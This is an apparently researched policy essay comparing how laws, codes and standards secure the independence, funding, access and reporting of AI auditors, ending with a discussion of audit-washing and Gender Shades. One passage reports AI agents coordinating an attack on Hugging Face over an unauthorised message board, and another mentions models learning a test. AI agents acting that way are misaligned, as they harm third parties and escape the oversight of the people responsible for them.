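*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, reports interviews with 16 people who worked under the law or had expertise in it. They disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the study distinguishes four roles among people calling themselves auditors. Auditors also struggled to get data from vendors and employers. The study concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most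 companies considered their tools exempt.

Official enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. As with the repeat readings in Gujarat, nobody knew how unreliable the first check was until someone with no stake in it repeated it.

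### Which ties disqualify an assessor?

Other rules bar more relationships than New York's, but each leaves different ones alone. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires an annual audit of the largest platforms' compliance, including how they manage the risks from their recommendation algorithms. The auditing organisation must be independent of the platform and have no conflict of interest with it. The article adds three specific limits:

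- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The ban on later services removes the most obvious reward for a lenient audit. But it covers only services related to the audited matters, so an accounting firm could still earn far more from advising the same platform on tax than from auditing it. The ten-year limit also lets an auditor stay for a long time, and the platform chooses the successor, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors.

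The EU AI Act sets stricter conditions, but they apply to few systems. For example, it classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk but lets the developer check its own compliance. The Act requires an outside check mainly for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems whose developers have not fully applied official technical standards. In these cases the assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

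A notified body must be independent of the developer, of the developer's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could conflict with its judgement. The condition about competitors is unusual. It is sensible because a rival of the assessed company may own part of the assessor, as the case of Goodfire illustrates.

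The Illinois act focuses on financial ties and bars a large frontier developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic therefore could not use Goodfire for its Illinois audit while it held a stake in Goodfire, but OpenAI apparently could, because the act does not mention competitors. The act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint investment with Anthropic gives either company an interest in the other.

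The Illinois act requires an auditor to describe any conflicts of interest among its staff in the report, but disclosure does not remove the incentives those conflicts create. The act does not specifically ban auditors from auditing their own earlier work or negotiating a job with the developer.

Of the American laws, California's AB 1405 sets the most detailed independence rules. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. The auditor may not evaluate anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. Nobody may work on an audit of a company that employed them within the past 12 months if their job there had a material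 role in the subject of the audit. People taking part in an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client.

METR's October assessment would clearly break that last rule if it were a covered audit, because one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The rule does not stop an auditor from applying for a job with the client days after signing the report. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped that provision.

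AB 1405 also deems a licensed accountant or accounting firm to have met its requirements on independence and competence if it follows its own profession's standards. This is defensible for conflicts of interest, because the profession's standards on independence are well developed. It is less reassuring on competence, because although accountants' rules require them to be competent for each job, an accounting licence is little evidence that a firm can tell whether a model's safeguards work.

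SB 813 covers a smaller group, the independent verification organisations that California will designate as expert assessors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. The agency has until January 2028 to turn these considerations into criteria, and must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know what is technically feasible, but their employers will be among the companies the verifiers assess.

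California will vet assessors, but no law requires companies to hire them. Illinois will require companies to hire auditors without any public body vetting those auditors. The Illinois penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers, and the act creates no register from which the state could remove a careless auditor.

### Who chooses and who pays?

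In almost all these systems, the assessed party chooses and pays its assessor. A platform under the Digital Services Act does so "at its own expense". A developer under the EU AI Act can normally pick any suitable notified body. Illinois lets the developer hire and pay its auditor, and SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates.

The Digital Services Act, Illinois and SB 813 all use the usual protection, a ban on fees that depend on the findings. This prevents the crudest arrangement, paying a bonus for a pass, but doesn't govern who gets next year's contract. An Illinois developer needs an audit every year, so an auditor who hopes to return knows when the developer will decide. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers on a flat fee still favoured their clients. These bans are worth having, but they are unlikely to achieve much on their own.

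Under Connecticut's pilot programme, companies can volunteer their AI systems for checking against risk standards set by the state. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five entities to do the checking, and a public policy institute will evaluate the programme (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a company that passes can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. If it can choose its verifier, it therefore has a reason to look for the most lenient one. California's SB 813 creates a milder version of this risk by making an audit that followed a recognised standard relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm.

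The US government's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements used another way to choose a reviewer. Meta made the choice, but the government could challenge it in court. The two sides agreed on Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Meta had built a system to make the people who saw a housing advertisement resemble the wider audience that the advertiser had targeted. By the end of 2023, the difference between the two audiences had to be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of the advertisements, and no more than 10% by estimated race or ethnicity for 81%. Guidehouse checked whether Meta met these targets.

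Guidehouse had less reason than an ordinary contractor to please Meta, because Meta did not have the final say over Guidehouse's appointment or what the reviewer could see. The numerical targets also helped because they left little to the reviewer's discretion. But the arrangement covered only one company and one kind of advertising, and it was due to end in June 2026. It also depended on a lawsuit, so having courts appoint reviewers for hiring tools in the same way would require someone to sue over each tool.

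### What can the assessor insist on seeing?

Local Law 144 gives auditors no right of access, which helps explain the difficulties that Groves and colleagues describe. An auditor who cannot get the data can refuse the job, but the employer can then look for another who will accept less data.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, and it must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that examines a developer's technical documentation can see the training and testing data and, if other checks prove insufficient, the model and its parameters. That amounts to white-box access, though only for the few systems that need a notified body.

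Illinois grants auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the developer may require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are normal precautions against leaks, but they make it harder for auditors to recheck the evidence later or defend a finding that the developer disputes.

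The act protects certain employees who tell the state, federal authorities or specified people inside the company about dangers. It does not cover reports to outside auditors, so an engineer who volunteers a concern to the auditor would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. This looks like a serious omission after OpenAI's dismissals in a dispute that involved communication with METR.

AB 1405 does not give the auditor a right of access, but it requires the auditor to report any material gaps in the evidence or access it had, so the client receives an accurate account of what it withheld.

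The EU's code of practice addresses frontier AI more directly. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but it also gives companies a reason not to search very hard.

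After release, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct. This promise addresses intimidation, which most of the other rules do not cover. The code's weakness is that it does not spell out what "adequate" access means in practice, so a company and an evaluator can disagree about it in good faith.

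Of these provisions, only Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outsiders a right to a company's internal data without an agreement with the company. Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the platform. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the data and the time they ask for are necessary for the research and proportionate to it, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request, but it must propose another way to provide the data or suitable alternative data.

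A study under Article 40 could be fully independent, since the platform does not choose the researchers, pay them or approve their paper. But Article 40 covers only research on systemic risks from the largest platforms and search engines. A university team could not use it to examine the ranking tool, because a vendor of hiring software is far too small.

### Who gets to read the report?

A New York employer has to publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the selection rates and ratios for each group. Readers can use this summary to check the arithmetic, but not whether the data were complete.

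Platforms must publish their Digital Services Act audit reports within three months of receiving them, along with an account of what they did about the recommendations. They may remove confidential information and material that would create security risks, but they must send the complete report to the national regulator and the European Commission and explain each removal, so these authorities can judge whether it was justified.

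Illinois omits this check. A developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and it sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to it. The act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

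The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. But Anthropic's redactions of METR's work show how much a developer can remove for reasons that sound legitimate and that outsiders cannot check. Letting the Attorney General read the full report would be an easy improvement and would not expose secrets to competitors.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client and keeps a copy for ten years, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report. Californians will be able to look up an auditor's registration and report misconduct, but without seeing the audits they will seldom know when misconduct has occurred. SB 813 similarly requires verification organisations to report each year on their methods and changes to their funding, but not on their findings.

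### AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. It is the only one of these rules that evaluators wrote for themselves. SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, helped develop the standard and describes how it meets each part.

The first part concerns access and resources. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the release version, and for another without safety filters or safety training. In its reports, SecureBio lists the versions it could use and says whether its access was too limited to judge any relevant question. This resembles AB 1405's rule about gaps in the evidence, except that SecureBio's reports are public.

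AEF-1's payment rules are closer to the laws than its origin might suggest. They allow evaluators to take money from developers, but not on terms that depend on the results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which companies pay. It also lets no developer have organisational or financial control over its work, and it discloses other potential conflicts.

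The provisions on autonomy go further than those in most of the laws. The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public report. A developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but it may not remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Illinois, by comparison, lets the developer itself redact and publish the auditor's report.

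As an added precaution, SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks that no outsider has seen and compares a model's performance on those with its performance on the others. A large difference would suggest that the model had learned the test. OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath solutions shows why this precaution is useful.

AEF-1's main weakness is enforcement. No regulator can fine an evaluator for ignoring it, and a developer that dislikes its terms can hire an evaluator that has not adopted it. The standard's accompanying form also had no question covering METR's job talks, which AB 1405 would forbid in a covered audit. AEF-1 is stronger than the state laws on who controls the report, but weaker than California's on personal conflicts.

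### The same consultancy under six rules

Suppose a consultancy helped the ranking firm write its procedure for handling applicants' complaints in March. The consultancy had no involvement with the tool. In September, the firm hires the same consultancy, for a fixed fee, to assess both the tool's selection rates and the complaints procedure. During the assessment, one of the consultants starts negotiating a job with the firm. The consultancy and the firm own no part of each other.

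Most of these rules would not apply to a hiring tool, but their tests of independence can still be compared as if they did.

| Rule | Would the consultancy qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Probably | It did not use, develop or distribute the tool, and job talks are not yet employment |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | No | It sold related advice within the previous 12 months |
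| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Probably not | Its consultancy work conflicts with its independent judgement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, but the report must describe the conflicts |
| California AB 1405 | No | It would be evaluating its own procedure, and the job talks are forbidden |
| AEF-1 | Probably, if it discloses the earlier work | The fee does not depend on the result |

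Some of these conclusions would change for an assessor with a different history. A consultancy that resold the ranking tool to employers three years ago, and has done nothing for the firm since, could never audit the tool under Local Law 144. It would meet the 12-month limit in the Digital Services Act, though a regulator might still object under the article's general ban on conflicts of interest.

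The first consultancy could also try to qualify by replacing the consultant who wants to leave and dropping the complaints procedure from the assessment. It would then probably satisfy AB 1405. It might also satisfy Article 37, since its earlier advice would arguably no longer relate to the matters under audit. The firm could then truthfully advertise an assessment by an independent auditor, but nobody would have checked what happens when a rejected applicant complains.

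## How can assessors be chosen, paid and equipped without becoming dependent?

Even if fees are banned from depending on the findings, an assessor still hopes for next year's contract. Suppose the firm that sells the applicant-ranking tool pays a consultancy $100,000 for an annual assessment, and a critical report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Criticising the tool would cost the consultancy an average of $40,000 in next year's income, even though the contract contains no penalty.

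Shopping for a lenient assessor can bias results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose the tool is a borderline case, and each of three conscientious assessors has a 30% chance of passing it. If their judgements are unrelated, a firm that can try all three and publish only the best report has a 66% chance of a pass. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency would go to another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

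Changing who pays would not remove an assessor's fear of losing access. Brundage and colleagues add that the prospect of bad press for the company can lead assessors to soften their criticism.

### What an assessment costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an assessment at the first of their four AI Assurance Levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. Assessments at the third and fourth levels need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Automation may reduce these costs, but assessors may need more computing power as the stakes rise.

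Computing can already be a large part of the cost of an assessment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's AI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, the three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. If the investigators had split these between them and spent one minute on each, reading them all would have taken about 49 eight-hour days.

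The investigators used AI to help, and spent an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). The credits alone, before any salaries, cost as much as an entire assessment at the first level might. The investigators warned that relying on these credits could weaken the investigation. An assessor in this position needs the company's products to examine its conduct, and has to trust them to summarise the evidence accurately.

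### Who else could pay?

As an alternative, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a shared fund that would select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would probably cover a year of continuous assessment at the contributing company, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates, so a shortage of money is not a good reason to keep the present system.

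A company can stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a report it dislikes. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post, is partly protected from this. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, which received an initial $130 million over six years, and cannot end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the trust still depends on Meta for further funding. An AI company could similarly put several years' fees in an irrevocable trust, which would protect the assessors until the money ran low.

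Under a compulsory levy, companies could not opt out of funding assessments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites American drug companies, which since 1992 have paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. Under its plan for AI, a fund administrator independent of both companies and assessors would collect the fees. The administrator would pay assessors for completing agreed stages of the work, and would never pay more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A bonus for each fault would give assessors a reason to exaggerate. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto.

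A levy needs legislation, and companies could lobby to keep it low. Two of the plan's four authors work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain business from it. This conflict of interest is no reason to reject the plan, but the public body that approves the fees should independently check how much assessment is necessary.

Public funding lets assessors work without any payment from AI companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of Britain's AI Security Institute at £66 million, far more than its American counterpart's, and its technical staff at over 100. But governments can cut these budgets, and public salary limits make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. Charities can pay higher salaries, but Koivula and Tlaie consider their support too unpredictable and too small to sustain the whole field.

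The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the funders and of each other. Because there are two funders with different interests, neither has complete control, although the institute would still suffer if either withdrew.

Insurers might also pay for assessments. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a strong reason to want an accurate report. The idea has a precedent in Germany. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices.

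AI is harder to insure than boilers because a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once, whereas one boiler exploding does not set off the others. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. They think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers also care mainly about losses they would have to cover. If rejected applicants seldom sue, the ranking firm's insurer has little reason to pay anyone to look for age bias.

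### Who chooses the assessor?

Paying assessors centrally would achieve little if the assessed party still chose them, because assessors who wanted more work would still have to please that party. The Gujarat trial therefore paid auditors centrally and assigned them to plants at random.

AI assessments vary too much for assessors to be assigned purely at random. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that assessors bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee on which neither companies nor bidders had a vote would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and could rotate the work if several assessors qualified. The company could object to an assessor who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but could not choose the assessor it preferred.

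British financial regulation already sometimes separates paying for a review from choosing the reviewer. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to be reviewed by a "skilled person" at the firm's expense, and can appoint that person itself. It can also let the firm choose the reviewer, which brings back some of the pressure to please the firm.

When a committee assigns assessors, they also have a reason to please the committee rather than the company. This is an improvement only if the committee rewards accurate work, which requires someone to check the work's accuracy. If the committee judged assessors by whether they finished on time and avoided complaints, their reports could be as lenient as the ones companies buy for themselves.

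### Revenue caps, cooling-off periods and consulting bans

Some professions cap the fees from one client at 10% of a firm's total revenue. Under that cap, an assessor that charged one company $1 million would need at least $10 million in total revenue. Under a 15% cap, it would need about $6.7 million. Either amount is a lot for an organisation of 15 to 20 people, roughly the size of Apollo Research in January 2026.

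A cap therefore favours big accounting and consulting firms, which have plenty of other income but may sell other services to the same AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. A cap on fees would also not cover donated computing. Credits worth $400,000 would make up 10% of a $4 million budget, but an assessor that accepted them and charged no fees would record no income from the company.

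Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a company and its assessor. Waiting before joining the assessor reduces the familiarity and self-review threats, and waiting before joining the company makes a job there less useful as a reward for a favorable report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if recent employees may still work as subcontractors, one of them could do all the real work while the lead auditor serves as a front. As a partial solution, they propose requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives lead auditors something to lose if they act as a front, but it does not show who did the work.

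*Key Institutional Considerations* would bar AI assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Such a ban addresses a problem seen at the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

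This is harder in AI, because assessors and clients often have to decide together what the system should achieve. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*: "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good." An assessor who helps a client choose the pass mark and then measures the system against it is partly a consultant. Until there are agreed standards, one organisation could help set the criteria and another could test the system. That would cost more, but it would at least stop an assessor from choosing a pass mark that its client is sure to reach.

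### Who checks the assessors?

Shea Brown, who runs the assessment company BABL AI, told Fathom that the field should build accreditation for assessors first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".

Proposals for a body to oversee AI assessors usually model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to supervise the auditors of American public companies. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would set standards, inspect assessors' work, and fine assessors or revoke their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than a government department. Several governments could appoint its directors, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make the body harder to capture.

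The body could give a second assessor the same access and ask it to repeat an assessment, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes choosing some assessments for review at random and others because they are high-stakes or have attracted credible complaints. An assessor whose conclusions lacked support would have to do more work at its own expense.

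The same paper proposes testing assessors as forensic laboratories test their staff, by mixing simulated cases into ordinary work. For example, the supervisor could send an assessor a ranking tool with a known bias against older applicants. Over many such cases, the supervisor would learn how often each assessor finds and reports faults. This is very hard to learn from real assessments because nobody knows how many faults there were.

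Repeating an assessment is expensive and might cost another $1 million at the second assurance level. A supervisor may also end up checking only paperwork if nobody agrees on which tests are valid, and it would probably need a new law before it could punish anyone. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the quality of assessments, published at least every three months. These reports could embarrass a careless assessor but not stop it from working.

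### Who controls the computers and the models?

An assessor with secure funding may still depend on someone else's computers. Adan and colleagues analyse this problem with a framework called PAAI, after its four dimensions:

- Power covers two kinds of authority. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.
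- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, including how long they last and whether they are renewable.
- Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- Independence concerns whether the evaluator can choose, run, publish and continue its work without needing anyone's approval.

They applied the framework to twelve evaluation projects in Africa between November 2022 and December 2025.

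| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, wholly or partly | Outsiders | Two international joint tests; two medical studies led from the US and Spain | None or minimal in the joint tests; not rated in the medical studies |
| African teams | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African teams | Shared | Lelapa's InkubaLM | Partial |
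| African teams | African teams | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |
| African teams | Nobody, as they ran no models | A critique of a medical test; a review of AI in universities | Only for the written analysis |

IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing power, each requiring a separate application. Its team could design and publish the tests but had no guaranteed computing power to repeat them on the next year's models.

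High independence did not require a large budget. The SAfriSenti team, which tested how well models detect sentiment in African languages, relied on volunteers, its universities' hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Sunbird, in Uganda, used a charitable grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time for its speech recognition study. But neither project tried to test a frontier company's unreleased model, which would require more than a small grant and a university computer.

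Hardware was not always the obstacle. The Spanish-led study of foetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but researchers elsewhere designed the evaluation and analysed the results, and giving the hospitals better computers would not have changed that.

To find out whether the pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the ten-member international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Neither Canada nor Kenya is recorded as having run models in any of the three. Canada is rich, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, though either country may have chosen its role.

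In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring tools. This is a practical drawback of separating the people who understand a test from those who run it.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure authority and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample is also small, and the public record may leave out some of what participants did. The study therefore does not show that free credits made anyone's findings more favorable to the companies that supplied the credits. It is useful for identifying what a particular evaluator lacks, since an evaluator with no say over scoring needs different help from one whose credits are about to expire.

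Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get computing and model access directly, on written terms that last several years. Each should also lead the work on at least one topic, including its scoring. A pooled fund could buy credits at the normal price for assessors of frontier models, so that none of them had to accept credits as a gift. The company could still close an assessor's account, so the assessor would also need a contract or law that guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever the findings.

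### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

A researcher without an access agreement may still lose an ordinary account or be sued. For example, the university team that sent invented applications to the ranking tool may have broken the vendor's terms of use. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from these consequences if they meet certain conditions.

Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, researchers would have to test in good faith under published rules, disclose problems responsibly, and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. Companies could offer this protection by contract without waiting for a law, as many already do for people who report security flaws in software.

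Some tests only work if the company does not know about them. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether an AI company would notice a criminal who splits a harmful task across several accounts. If the company gave the researcher special accounts, the test would not show how the company treats ordinary customers. The researcher may have to break the terms of use to get a meaningful answer.

A safe harbour does not give researchers extra access. It also leaves them with some uncertainty, because a court or company may decide only afterwards whether they met the conditions. A student without a lawyer might still choose not to take the risk.

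Hired assessors want legal protection too. They are usually much smaller than the companies they assess, so one lawsuit over a critical report could cost far more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues worry that assessors will turn down the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny matters most. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the assessor liable for harm. A draft bill that circulated in the US Congress in June 2026 would have made licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That seems too generous, because it would protect a verifier that carelessly passed a dangerous system.

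### Would strict rules leave too few assessors?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many of them share friends, former employers and opinions with the staff of AI companies. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator was "nearly impossible" because the institutions to support one did not yet exist.

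Only some of the proposed rules shrink this group, however. Bans on shareholders, recent employees and consultants exclude many people. Paying assessors from a common fund and having a committee assign them exclude nobody, though assignment works better with more candidates. The shortage of experts is therefore a reason to be flexible about an assessor's past, but not to let companies choose and pay their own assessors.

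Most of the proposed compromises limit what a conflicted expert may do. Brundage and colleagues would confine recent employees to narrow tasks and let specialist organisations work together under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole assessment. They want any departure from the normal rules justified and prominently disclosed. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work and gain experience.

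Brundage and colleagues suggest increasing the supply of assessors by training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the necessary skills. Some of those students will hope to work for an AI company later, so cooling-off rules would still matter. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes approving assessors for particular kinds of work, so a small team that understood hiring software could assess the ranking tool without knowing about biological weapons. It also proposes adjusting the paperwork to an assessor's size, since a five-person team can declare its conflicts of interest without a compliance department.

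Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new ways of paying assessors by the end of 2026. The large AI companies could create a pooled fund themselves. Koivula and Tlaie had already suggested in July 2025 that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, should provide the initial funding.

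## Why does the kind of assessment matter for accountability?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

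Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because otherwise an actor could hand over information and carry on as before. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity that ends an official's career. The forum also doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, a public audit office can usually expose waste but not punish it, so it depends on parliament to pressure the minister.

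By this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. If the ranking firm publishes its selection rates, nobody has to examine them, and the firm does not have to answer questions. But if a rejected applicant sues, a judge can demand the records, question the firm about them and award damages.

Like the audit office, an assessor usually relies on someone else to act on her findings. Her value to accountability therefore depends on who receives those findings, whether they have good reason to believe them, and what they can do about them.

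### What each kind of assessment supplies

An internal assessment mainly informs a company's own managers and directors, who can order a change before the product hurts anyone. It also leaves records. BSA, the software industry's trade association, points out in *Enhancing AI Accountability* (2024) that engineers who assess their own system have to write down why they chose their training data and tests. Other teams can then decide whether a risk needs attention from senior staff. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) adds that outside assessors can check these records if the company gives them access.

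An external assessment lets people rely on claims they cannot check themselves. Anthropic says it invites evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of that information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators examine the evidence and publish their reasoning. The public therefore judges Anthropic partly through people Anthropic chose, and needs to know the terms on which they work.

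A fully independent assessment can produce findings that the company did not look for or would not have published. The ranking firm had no reason to announce that its tool gave older applicants lower scores, and might not have known.

These contributions are most useful together. Suppose a rejected applicant reads the university team's paper and sues. The court orders the firm to produce its internal assessments, which show that an engineer noticed the age gap a year earlier. The firm then agrees to fix the tool, and an outside assessor with access to the new version confirms that the gap has closed. The university team could not have proved what the firm knew, and the firm's records would probably have stayed private without the paper. NTIA recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluations for similar reasons.

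### Audit-washing

A company can get credit for accountability without its burdens if people mistake a weak assessment for a strong one. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published in 2022, calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. An inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company is following the law or its own principles and, at worst, helps excuse harm it should have revealed.

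Audit-washing can occur without a false statement. HireVue's press release quoted a real finding from its assessor, ORCAA, but readers could easily think that ORCAA had examined more than it had.

It can also happen when a public authority orders the assessment. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor, who checks the company against its own goals instead of an outside standard. According to the German Marshall Fund, the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle has shown that success in these assessments has little to do with good privacy practice. In one assessment, Google appeared to have complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period under review.

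The damage comes when people stop scrutinizing the tool. An employer that believes an independent assessor has cleared the ranking tool may skip its own test, and a journalist may drop the story. As a result, the firm might face fewer questions than if it had commissioned no assessment.

Suppose the consultancy's report on the ranking tool contains the sentence "We found no evidence of unfair treatment." An employer considering buying the tool learns the terms of the assessment one at a time.

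| What the employer learns | What the employer can reasonably conclude |
|---|---|
| An "independent" consultancy wrote the report | The tool is probably fair |
| At the firm's request, the consultancy tested for bias by sex and race but not by age | The tool is probably fair to women and ethnic minorities, but may be unfair to older applicants |
| The firm selected the applications for the test | The tool gave fair results on applications that the firm picked |
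| The firm could have withheld the report | The same, but there may be worse reports that the firm did not release |
| The consultancy will repeat the test on the employer's own past applicants, including by age | The employer can soon get much better evidence |

The report's wording is the same throughout, and the consultancy may have been entirely honest. The report's value also depends on who reads it. Before the repeat test, it gives some evidence to an employer worried mainly about sex discrimination, but a judge hearing a 58-year-old's claim should give it almost no weight.

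*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that every assessment should produce a public statement with required sections on what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limits. A finding about one version of a system in one workplace would not automatically apply to another version or workplace. Assessors could also report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so a company could not get a pass by withholding information. These rules would make audit-washing harder, although a company could still leave the section on limits out of its press release.

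### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is probably the best-known case of outsiders changing AI products without any authority over the companies that made them. The researchers tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program misclassified fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men but at least a fifth of the darker-skinned women.

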